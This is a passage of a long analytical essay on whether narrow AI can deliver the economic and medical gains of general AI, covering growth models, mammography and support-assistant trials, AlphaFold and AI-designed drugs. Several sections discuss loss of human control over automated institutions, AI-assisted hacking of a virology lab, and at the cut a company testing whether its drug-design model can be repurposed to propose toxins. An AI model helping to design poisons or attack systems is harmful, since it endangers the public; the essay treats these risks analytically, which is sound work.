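Erdil and Barnett conclude that an AI able to do a medical scientist's whole job could also do most other jobs. They went through 14 of the job's tasks and judged that only six required nothing but abstract reasoning. Only one of the five most important tasks fit that description, and the other four included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples.

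Their ratings are guesses, and some may already be out of date. For instance, they class planning a study as more than abstract reasoning, but an AI agent that can work on a long project might now do much of it. Preparing a tissue sample still requires physical work. If Erdil and Barnett are right, society could have research-led growth without automating everything, but only by building a general system and then restricting it to research. That would limit the system's uses without removing its dangerous capabilities.

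AI research itself might be an exception, because much of it happens on computers. Jones and Tonetti cite Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2025) among works that consider explosive growth possible if AI automates the production of ideas. Davidson et al. study a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, offsetting the way new ideas become harder to find. They leave aside bottlenecks in the rest of the economy.

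Erdil and Barnett think the loop would probably stall. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and getting more of it takes physical work. They calculate that if ideas and experiments can replace each other only as easily as labour and capital do in manufacturing, the loop would stop before software became ten times more efficient. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of how easily ideas and experiments replace each other in AI research.

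Even if the loop worked, narrow AI would not be enough for very fast growth. AI research adds little to income directly, so the growth would have to come from the more capable systems it produced taking over work across the economy.

### What narrow AI could and could not deliver

If explosive growth requires machines to do nearly every task, no single narrow system can produce it. This supports the bundling claim for explosive growth. A society that refused to build general AI would probably have to do without 10 percent growth for a long time.

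A large collection of narrow systems is harder to rule out. Narrow machines such as combine harvesters, welding robots and barcode scanners account for most of the automation since 1950. Even the fast simulation bases its pace on the computer industry between 1987 and 2017, before today's general AI models existed. The economic model treats a thousand single-task machines the same as one machine that can do all thousand tasks.

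The case for needing general AI therefore depends on the tasks that remain. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will keep rewiring old buildings and negotiating delicate business deals for several decades. Such work is full of unplanned situations, which specialised machines handle badly. At the historical pace of automating 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, reducing the human share from 19 percent to 2 percent would take about 130 years. At the computer industry's pace of about 4 percent, it would take 56 years. A general system that learned new tasks easily could make that reduction much sooner.

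A collection of narrow systems might not be safe either. Jones and Tonetti count management among the tasks that machines could take over. If machines ran nearly every factory, power station and bank, few people would be able to notice or correct a mistake, however narrow each machine was. Part of the danger of losing control comes from removing people, which explosive growth requires whether the systems are narrow or general.

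Smaller gains do not require automating nearly every task. If growth rose from 2 to 3 percent, incomes after 40 years would be almost 50 percent higher than if it had stayed at 2 percent, and people could still do many of the essential tasks. The argument also concerns only income, whereas most of AI's benefit in Jones's earlier model comes from longer lives.

### Why the harms may come before the gains

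When production depends on weak links, damage to a single link can cause a large loss of output, although large gains require improving almost every link. In the ten-step job, making one step instantaneous cuts the time from ten hours to nine and raises output by 11 percent. Slowing the same step to a tenth of its speed makes the job take 19 hours and cuts output by 47 percent.

Jones uses this asymmetry to argue that the danger may come before the gains. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he names a virology lab and the financial system as targets for someone with an AI that is superhuman at software engineering. On the podcast that McDowell wrote up, he said that an AI able to do everything the best software engineer can do on a computer is either here already or will easily arrive within five years. Yet he calculates that unlimited software would add only about 2 percent to GDP.

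Balsinde's summary draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same model, that people may have time to deal with inequality and existential risk if explosive growth is 75 years away. That may be true of dangers that appear only when machines run most of the economy, but slower growth gives no extra time to prepare for a danger that needs only a single AI capability.

Jones's argument shows that serious damage can come early, but not that it would be catastrophic. Economies often recover from a broken link. When the manufacturer Foxconn had trouble producing an iPhone, Apple lost sales for a while. A bank that loses its records may restore them from copies. Of Jones's examples, the virology lab leads most directly to mass death, although a very long failure of the electric grid could also kill many people.

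Defenders can also reinforce the links. A bank can use AI to search its own software for flaws and repair them before an attacker finds them, and it can add backups. Suppose a chain has ten links, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. The whole chain then has a 9.6 percent chance of failing. If every link has an equally reliable backup that fails for unrelated reasons, the chance falls to 0.1 percent. A backup that runs the same software offers much less protection, because one flaw can disable both.

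Attackers have weak links too. A person who wants to spread a virus must design it, obtain materials, grow it and release it. An AI that helps only with the design leaves the other steps as hard as before, and defenders need to block only one of them, which favours the defence. Computer crime favours the attacker more, because nearly every step takes place on a computer and one capable system might carry out the whole attack. Jones's example of the virology lab is worrying because a successful hack might let someone get around some of the physical steps.

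Attackers may also be faster than defenders. An AI system might find a flaw in minutes, but people at thousands of banks, hospitals and power companies must test, approve and install the repair. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would delay these defences along with the economic gains, while criminals can use a new tool without an organisation's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

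Somebody has to pay for that resilience, and AI companies don't bear the full cost of the damage their systems could do to others. In his May slides, Jones says it would be easy to justify spending a third of 1 percent of US GDP, or about $100 billion, on safety. He also asks whether governments should tax the chips that run AI to pay for this. Such spending could greatly help banks and power grids, where staff can repair a broken link after an attack. But most of the protection against a deadly virus would have to be in place before anyone released it.

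## AI that assists people: breast-cancer screening and customer support

Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out most of what AI could add by making people better at their own jobs. Researchers have measured that contribution in two large deployments: Swedish breast-cancer screening and customer support for an American software company. The screening system is a narrow AI that only looks for cancer in mammograms (breast X-rays). The support assistant runs on a general language model, but the company used it only to suggest replies and technical documents to human agents.

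### One reader or two

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for mammography screening. Two radiologists normally read every scan, although breast radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could reduce this work without missing more cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or the usual two readings.

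In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each woman's scans from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the program also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or higher.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the number of cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up.

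| | AI-supported screening | Two readings |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

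Cancers that appear between screenings tend to be aggressive, so they are an important test of whether using AI to save labour is safe. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer of these cancers to 18 percent more. The study aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and narrowly did so.

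Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Radiologists would probably have found some of the other 65 at the next screening, in which case AI led to earlier diagnosis. Others may never have caused harm, so treating them would not have helped. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. MASAI is therefore strong evidence that AI can save scarce labour, but weaker evidence about mortality, which matters most in Jones's model.

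### A language model that drafts replies

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents who answered small-business owners' technical questions by chat. The AI assistant in the study was built on OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. Its developer trained it further on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. It suggested replies and links to technical documents, which agents could use, edit or ignore. On average, they followed 38 percent of its suggestions.

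The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Each new user needed a three-hour training session, and only two people could teach it, so agents on the same team started at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare agents who had the assistant with similar agents who didn't yet.

Managers chose which agents got the AI assistant first, and those agents were already somewhat more productive than the rest. In a simple comparison, agents with the assistant solved 24 percent more problems per hour. The gain fell to 15 percent when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each agent with his or her own earlier record and allowed for experience. A pilot in which the company randomly picked about half of roughly 50 workers to get the assistant gave similar results.

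Less skilled and less experienced agents solved about 30 percent more problems per hour with the assistant. Agents with two months of experience who used it did as well as agents with more than six months who didn't. The most skilled agents solved about as many problems per hour as before, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. This is likely because the model passed on the habits of the best agents, who had little to learn from it.

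GPT-3 is far weaker than today's leading models. A company that wants this benefit doesn't need a model that can find flaws in a bank's software or plan a biology experiment.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, in which randomly chosen support agents received an assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. These agents finished chats sooner and customers rated them more highly, but just as many customers came back within three days with the same problem. The weakest agents benefited most. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers returned, perhaps because these agents handled several chats at once and the assistant disrupted their routine.

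If every worker in the economy became 15 percent more productive, the gain would equal about seven years of growth at 2 percent. This large benefit would raise the level of output but not its rate of growth.

### The case for assisting workers

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Brynjolfsson argues that companies and researchers put too much effort into machines that imitate people. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine's answers could pass for a person's. If machines can do what workers do, employers no longer need the workers, who lose the power to demand a share of what the economy produces. The trap is that workers then also lose the political power they would need to change their situation. If AI instead helps people do new things, employers still need them.

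Brynjolfsson also thinks augmentation creates more wealth than automation. He imagines that the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, from herding sheep to repairing carts. They would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, and about 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

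Jones and Tonetti found that most productivity growth since 1950 came from giving machines new tasks, which seems to contradict this. The two claims may be compatible, because a machine that takes over one task can free people to invent another. But their finding means that a policy of avoiding all automation would probably be costly.

According to Brynjolfsson, three groups have reasons to prefer replacement:

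- Researchers find it easier to copy a skill that people already have than to invent a new one.
- Managers can often cut labour costs more easily than they can redesign a business.
- American politicians have taxed work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains, and a company with no employees also avoids payroll taxes.

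Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) make a similar case in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* but define the goal more strictly. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. A tool that helps people work faster may not do this, because the price of what they produce can fall when they produce more. A tool that lets beginners do experts' work may not either, because the experts then face more competition. Of the five kinds of technology they describe, only the kind that creates new tasks for people is clearly pro-worker.

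By this standard, neither deployment is clearly pro-worker. The chat assistant helped beginners catch up with experienced agents, which may eventually reduce the value of experience. In MASAI, the program replaced the second radiologist for most scans, which automated part of the job. The economist Joshua Gans complains that after reading the paper he still does not know what pro-worker AI is. The definition seems clear enough to apply afterwards, by looking at wages, but a company designing a new tool could easily guess wrong about whether it will qualify.

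Acemoglu and colleagues, like Brynjolfsson, blame incentives. Leading firms expect to earn more from replacing expertise than from extending it, and many AI researchers see building machines that exceed all human abilities as their field's highest goal. Acemoglu and colleagues' proposals include changing the tax code, investing in AI for health care and education, and giving workers rights over the expertise that companies use to train AI.

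### When people make the machine worse

Acemoglu and colleagues give a technical reason to expect that AI will often work better assisting people than replacing them. A system that works alone must be almost flawless, whereas an assistant can make mistakes because an expert will notice them. They compare such an assistant to a stethoscope, which helps a doctor without being infallible.

The evidence on human–AI teams is less encouraging. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, cited by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, combined more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

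Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time and an AI system does so 90 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right in 72 percent of cases and disagree in 26 percent. If the doctor settles the disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair will be right 85 percent of the time, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone. To do better than the AI alone, the doctor must pick the right answer in more than 69 percent of the disagreements.

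Doctors may find that difficult. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, had a median score of 76 percent, versus 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The researchers did not test why the doctors gained so little, but some may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

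People also accept bad advice. In another experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 80 to 20 percent. The researchers made the suggestions wrong far more often than a real system would, so the experiment doesn't show how often bad suggestions mislead radiologists in hospitals. It does show that an expert who reviews a suggestion won't necessarily catch a mistake in it.

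MASAI's design avoided some of these problems. A mark on a scan shows radiologists where to look, and they can check the spot in seconds, whereas checking a full diagnosis takes much of the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this difference may explain why AI has helped doctors find cancers and growths but not solve complex cases, though no trial has tested the explanation.

People who rely on AI may also lose the skill they need to check it. At four Polish centres, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies done without AI before their hospitals introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4 percent of those done without it afterwards. The comparison covered only three months on each side, and other things may have changed. By contrast, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that support agents who had used an AI assistant for a few months still worked faster when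 it failed than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its advice closely. Whether using AI builds or erodes skill probably depends on the task, so a company that relies on people to catch the AI's mistakes would need to test them without it.

### What happens to the radiologists

Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Brynjolfsson cites a US government database that lists 26 other tasks, such as comforting a worried patient and planning care with other doctors. In 2018, he and two colleagues looked at 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That study predates today's language models, so the result might be different now, but the point about radiologists doesn't depend on it.

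Automating part of a job can increase demand for the people who do the rest. Suppose reading scans takes half of a radiologist's time and AI halves that time. Each radiologist can then serve a third more patients. Hospitals will need more radiologists if lower costs and shorter waits increase the number of patients by more than a third, and fewer if the increase is smaller. Brynjolfsson gives the example of jet engines, which let each pilot carry many more passengers. Flying became so popular that airlines employed more pilots.

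Swedish breast screening is unlikely to follow the same path by itself. AI reduced the number of readings per woman from 2.07 to 1.15, so the programme would have to screen about 80 percent more women to keep the same readers busy, and it already invites every woman in the age group. Extra demand would have to come from radiologists' other work. AI-supported screening created some of that work, since doctors called back 83 more women and had 76 more cancers to treat. AJMC, a health-care publication, quotes Gommers as saying AI could free radiologists for other clinical tasks and might shorten waiting times. While radiologists are scarce, they seem more likely to move to other tasks than to lose their jobs.

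### Control, misuse and competition

The main advantage of augmentation for catastrophic risk is that a person decides what happens. The support assistant's messages reached customers only if a human agent chose to send them, so it had almost no way to act against the company's wishes. Wider use of augmentation would also keep people in banks and power stations who could refuse to continue when something went wrong.

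This protection depends on the person having the time, skill and authority to disagree. An employee who must approve hundreds of actions an hour may approve them all. The protection also covers only the job in question. One company can restrict a general model to drafting replies while another gives the same model control of a computer. This matters much less with a narrow system like Transpara. If a hospital removed the last radiologist, the program's mistakes might harm patients, but the program could still only score mammograms.

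Augmentation does little to prevent misuse, because the person who wants to cause harm is still the one making the decisions. It might even make misuse easier. In both customer-support studies, the weakest agents gained most from the assistants, and a similar pattern in biology or hacking would most help people who currently lack the skill to do serious damage. Answering software questions is very different from growing a virus, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But an AI system that helped biologists do entirely new kinds of work could be pro-worker in every sense Acemoglu and colleagues intend and still be dangerous if used by someone who wanted to cause harm.

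Competition may also turn AI assistants into replacements for people. In the example of the doctor and the machine, the pair was right 85 percent of the time and the machine alone 90 percent. A hospital that cared only about average accuracy would remove the doctor, and would also save a salary. Another hospital might keep the doctor to protect against a rare disaster, but a competitor that took the risk would have lower costs until the disaster happened. Companies face the same pressure to turn AI tools into agents.

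AI has already replaced people in some tasks. Alibaba's customers talk to a chatbot first and reach a human agent only if the chatbot cannot solve the problem. Sánchez describes a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its results. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond warn that companies may respond to their findings by hiring more beginners or by building AI that replaces support agents altogether.

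Equal taxes on labour and capital would weaken the incentive to replace people, though they wouldn't remove it where the machine is both cheaper and better. They would also apply equally to AI that reads mammograms and to an autonomous general agent, although only the second could contribute to a loss of control. To keep people in charge of the most important decisions, governments would probably need specific rules, such as requiring human approval before an AI system can shut down part of a power grid.

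## Protein structures and new drugs from specialised AI

Most of AI's benefit in Jones's model comes from longer lives. Better screening can provide only a small part of that gain, and most of the rest would have to come from new treatments. Researchers already use specialised AI to predict the shapes of proteins, choose which protein a drug should act on and design the drug. If such systems could deliver most of the medical benefit, society could have it without building general AI.

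### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape affects what the protein does and where a drug can attach to it. Scientists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. A computer can't try every possible shape, because even a small protein of 100 amino acids could fold in about 10^47 ways.

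AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) describes the main idea as comparing the protein with related proteins in many other organisms. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may stop the protein working unless the other changes to fit, so the two tend to change together as the protein evolves. AlphaFold uses these patterns to infer which parts of the chain lie close to each other, then predicts a position for every amino acid, with a confidence score.

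AlphaFold's success was possible because biologists had spent five decades solving about 130,000 different protein structures by experiment and putting them in a public database, as journals have required since the 1990s. At $100,000 each, those structures would cost about $13 billion to produce. Other databases hold hundreds of millions of protein sequences. Few problems in medicine come with so many correct answers to learn from, so AlphaFold's success may be hard to repeat elsewhere.

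In a contest held every two years, research groups predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released. The judges treat a score of 90 out of 100 as equal to an experimental result. Winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 before 2018, when the first AlphaFold scored nearly 60. AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. DeepMind published its code and 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021, and a year later it had released more than 200 million. It left out viral proteins for safety reasons, but anyone could run the public code on a viral protein's sequence.

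The predictions have limits. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of AlphaFold's predictions with about 100 experimental structures. Roughly 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold2 also usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a drug designer may need to know the shape it takes with a drug attached.

### What researchers did with the structures

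Hill and Stein found that experimenters kept solving protein structures at the same rate after 2021, but used AlphaFold's predictions as starting models when interpreting X-ray data. This method previously required the solved structure of a similar protein. The method's use rose by 21 percentage points for proteins with no known relative.

Hill and Stein measured the effect on other research by comparing two groups of proteins. About 8 percent of the proteins in a well-curated database already had an experimental structure, so a prediction added little. The rest gained a structure for the first time. Research on the second group grew by 16 to 25 percent relative to the first, and by 35 to 40 percent by 2024. The comparison can't separate extra research from research that would otherwise have gone to the better-known proteins.

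AlphaFold has helped researchers study how sperm and egg cells fuse. A laboratory had found an egg protein that zebrafish need for fertilisation but didn't know how it recognised sperm. With AlphaFold's help, the researchers identified three sperm proteins that might together enable this recognition, then confirmed the idea with experiments.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, also found a shift towards unfamiliar proteins. The share of experimental work on new kinds of protein had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The fall stopped after AlphaFold2's release, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than it would have been on the old trend. The shift came mainly from papers that cited AlphaFold, so the timing is less likely to be a coincidence.

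The evidence for a medical effect is much weaker. Hill and Stein found no increase in published experiments testing whether potential drugs attach to the proteins whose structures AlphaFold had revealed. Their estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their tests secret. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) studied 5 million publications, patents and protein structures. According to Google DeepMind (2025), this analysis suggests that research linked to AlphaFold2 is twice as likely as typical structural biology to be cited in clinical articles, though such citations do not show that the research led to a treatment. *Impacts of AI in science* acknowledges that DeepMind supported the study, and the laboratories that adopted AlphaFold may have been more productive anyway.

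Hill and Stein suggest that drug research has not followed because a protein's structure shows where a drug could attach but not whether attaching it would help a patient. To learn that, researchers must work out what the protein does in a disease, usually through experiments on cells and animals. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, but approved drugs act on only about 15 percent of those.

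### A drug whose target and molecule came from AI

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Untreated patients typically live two to three years after diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the scarring but do not reverse it. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used one AI platform to choose the protein the drug blocks and another to design the molecule.

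*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes both steps. The first platform analysed tissue data from patients, networks of interacting proteins, and the text of papers and grant applications. The researchers limited it to certain signalling proteins that a small molecule could reach and that were relatively new as targets, and it ranked one called TNIK first.

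Ren and colleagues cite earlier work connecting TNIK with several of the processes that drive fibrosis, though nobody had studied it as a target for treating this disease. The statement by the lead investigator of the drug's latest trial that TNIK "had never previously been linked to fibrosis" therefore seems too strong. The platform picked out a promising idea that was already partly in the literature, which is still useful when thousands of proteins are possible targets.

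The second platform designed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, using structures that other scientists had solved by experiment. Chemists made the best candidates and tested them. The early versions attached to TNIK strongly, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down too fast. Further rounds of design and testing produced rentosertib. It took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to having a molecule ready for formal safety testing. *AI Meets IPF*, written by the researchers behind the drug, puts the industry average at two and a half to four years.

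A phase 2a trial, an early test in patients, then compared three dosing schedules with a placebo for 12 weeks. It had 71 participants, 18 on each schedule and 17 on the placebo. Its main purpose was to check safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo. The researchers also measured how much air patients could forcefully breathe out after a full breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that this volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres (95 percent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by 20.3 millilitres (−116.1 to 75.6) in the placebo group.

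The difference of about 119 millilitres would matter to patients if it were real and lasted. But given the intervals, the true difference could be anything from roughly −10 to 250 millilitres, so chance could explain it. It is also the best result among three schedules, so it probably overstates the drug's effect a little.

A phase 3 trial should settle the question. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a plan to treat 320 patients for 52 weeks with either the drug or a placebo. The first patient received a dose in September 2026. The lead investigator, quoted by Insilico Medicine (2026), expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3 if all goes well, which is at least twice as long as the AI-assisted design took.

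The platforms are specialised, but they are not entirely separate from general AI. The one used to choose the target includes generative pretrained transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT. But both platforms compute on request and pursue no goals of their own, so they add almost nothing to the danger of losing control. Misuse is a separate risk, because a model that designs molecules might also design harmful ones.

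### An antibiotic at an earlier stage

Antibiotics are a good test for specialised AI because researchers can quickly check in a dish whether a compound kills bacteria. Researchers at McMaster University in Canada built SyntheMol-RL, a model that assembles new molecules from about 150,000 chemical building blocks. These can form up to 46 billion compounds, whereas even a large laboratory screen tests only about a million.

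A drug must do more than kill bacteria, since bleach does that too, as Jon Stokes, who leads the laboratory, points out in Technology Networks' *From Algorithms to Antimicrobials*. Earlier versions of the model often proposed compounds that would not dissolve in the body, so his team built solubility into the design process. The researchers chose one of 79 proposals for treating staph infections and named it synthecin. As a cream, it controlled a drug-resistant wound infection in mice, a result the team published in April 2026. Synthecin would still have to pass safety tests and trials in people before doctors could prescribe it.

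### What halving discovery time would save

Specialised AI mainly speeds up choosing a target, designing a molecule and some of the laboratory work in between. Stokes's group also used AI to help work out how another new antibiotic, enterololin, attacks bacteria. Stokes says in Technology Networks' *AI Accurately Predicts How a New IBD Antibiotic Works* that such a study can take two years and cost $2 million, while theirs took six months and cost $60,000.

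The later steps depend much more on how quickly bodies respond and institutions act. Researchers must give the drug to animals and watch for harm, recruit patients, treat them for long enough to see an effect, set up reliable manufacturing and wait for regulators to review the results. Hill and Stein put the typical total at 10 to 15 years. The table below divides 12 years into plausible stages to show what faster discovery would change.

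| Stage | Years now | Discovery halved | Trials halved instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a drug | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Animal and other safety tests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trials in people | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.25 |
| Remaining manufacturing work and regulatory review | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 12 | 10.5 | 8.75 |

The weak-links argument also applies to a single drug. Halving discovery time would bring the drug to patients 18 months sooner, cutting total development time by about 13 percent. Even instant discovery would cut only three years, less than halving the length of the trials would.

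The later stages of drug development can vary widely in length. Saquinavir, the first approved drug of its kind against HIV, took only six years, without any AI, because regulators created faster review procedures during the AIDS epidemic.

The table leaves out failure rates, which may matter more than speed. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach patients, often because blocking the chosen protein doesn't help. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many new drugs, even if none arrived sooner. We don't know whether AI can do this, and one drug in phase 3 is too little evidence to estimate a success rate.

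### The case that medicine needs general AI

The best-known case for a much larger gain is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. He predicts that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. By then, he thinks, people might be able to cure most diseases and perhaps live to about 150.

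Amodei imagines a virtual biologist that does nearly everything a human one does, rather than a better AlphaFold, and he objects to treating AI as a tool for analysing data. The virtual biologist would choose questions, invent methods, plan experiments and direct laboratory robots or human assistants. Millions of copies could work at once.

Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries drive much of biology's progress, many of them new ways to measure or change living things, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Scientists often could have made these discoveries years earlier, and a few talented people made a surprising share of them. He takes this to suggest that biology is short of talent, and that much more talent could speed up major discoveries tenfold or more. A system that only predicts protein shapes can't supply that talent, because a discovery like CRISPR requires someone to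 notice that a strange stretch of bacterial DNA is worth studying.

If general AI found much better drugs, trials would take less time than the 6.5 years in the table. Amodei argues that trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. He also points to the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators authorised in under a year.

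However, a smaller trial is more likely to miss side effects. A side effect that affects one patient in 100 has a one in five chance of not appearing at all in a trial with 160 patients on the drug, and a two in three chance in a trial with 40. Some effects also take time to appear however strong the drug is, especially those of a treatment meant to extend life by decades. Researchers might shorten the wait by finding early signs in the blood that reliably predict later health, but checking that the signs are reliable also takes years.

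The AlphaFold evidence fits part of Amodei's argument. If drug research has stalled on the newly revealed proteins because nobody knows what they do, a system that could plan the missing experiments would help where AlphaFold can't. But many of those experiments involve handling cells and animals, which is why Erdil and Barnett doubted that AI could do a medical scientist's job by reasoning alone. Amodei's emphasis may have shifted slightly. According to The Rundown AI's *Insilico’s AI-designed drug shows an early aging signal in lung disease patients*, he warned in a June 2026 essay that the systems for evaluating new treatments may struggle to keep up with the number of candidates.

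### What general models have added so far

In 2025 Google introduced an AI co-scientist, built on its general model Gemini. A researcher gives it a goal, and several agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them. It suggested existing compounds that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some of them inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. It also proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis, which scientists tested on small clusters of human liver tissue.

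The co-scientist's most famous result was an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had spent about a decade working this out and had not yet published the answer. The co-scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days. But the team's earlier papers already contained important parts of it, so the system may have combined published clues more than it made a new discovery. Researchers also chose the question and had done the experiments that showed the answer was right.

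Anthropic has claimed something closer to what Amodei imagined. Its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a search carried out "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents searched a huge DNA database for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most compelling. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern, somewhat like the one that led scientists to CRISPR, beside the gene for an unusual enzyme.

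Nobody knows yet what the enzyme system does. Amodei said it could be a new mechanism for editing genes, but the company has not shown this, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work. According to Scripps News, some outside experts called the finding early and incremental, though scientists also thought it was worth investigating further.

Whether Claude made the discovery independently is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes "essentially the same finding". His group had studied the system for four years and had shared their results with Claude while using it for their work, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times.

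If information from those conversations reached the agents, the case shows little about whether general AI can make discoveries. If it didn't, the agents noticed in a day something that specialists had thought worth years of study, which would support Amodei. Even then, noticing the pattern is only the first step, so it would be wrong to compare the agents' 21 hours with the Copenhagen group's four years as if both had done the same work.

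### How much of the gain belongs to narrow AI

No study has measured what share of AI's medical gains comes from narrow systems, and AI has so far produced hardly any gains through new drugs. When the rentosertib team published its patient results in 2025, no drug discovered with AI had made it through clinical trials. Neither narrow nor general AI has measurably lowered death rates through new drugs, let alone by the half assumed in Jones's model.

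Most of what AI has demonstrably contributed to medicine so far comes from specialised systems. They predicted protein structures, designed the drug that is now in phase 3 and found the extra cancers in Sweden. General models have mainly contributed hypotheses and early laboratory results. Timing may partly explain this, since AlphaFold2 came out two years before the first general models that could do much useful biology.

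It seems fair to expect narrow AI to shorten drug development by a year or two in the near future and to supply more drug candidates, including some for diseases that companies had neglected. The evidence doesn't show that either narrow or general AI could deliver decades of medical progress in a few years, so the largest medical benefit in the bundling claim remains a forecast.

Researchers could measure the medical benefits directly by tracking drugs found by narrow AI, general AI and older methods, and comparing how many reached patients and how many years of life they added. Drugs take ten years or more to develop, so the first useful results might not arrive until the late 2030s. By then it may be harder to separate narrow AI's contribution from general AI's, because a general agent can run AlphaFold as one of its tools.

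## Catastrophic risk in specialised AI: a drug-discovery model that proposed toxins, and AI-designed viruses

If specialised AI can provide a good part of the medical benefit, society could try to avoid the catastrophic risks by building no other kind of AI. That would work only if specialised systems were safe, and some of those closest to medicine may not be. Designing medicines requires knowledge of what harms people, and designing viruses to kill bacteria requires knowledge of how viruses work.

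### A drug-design model set to look for poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI to search for treatments for rare diseases. In 2020 a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited it to explain how people might misuse such software. The company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, decided to find out by trying to misuse it themselves.

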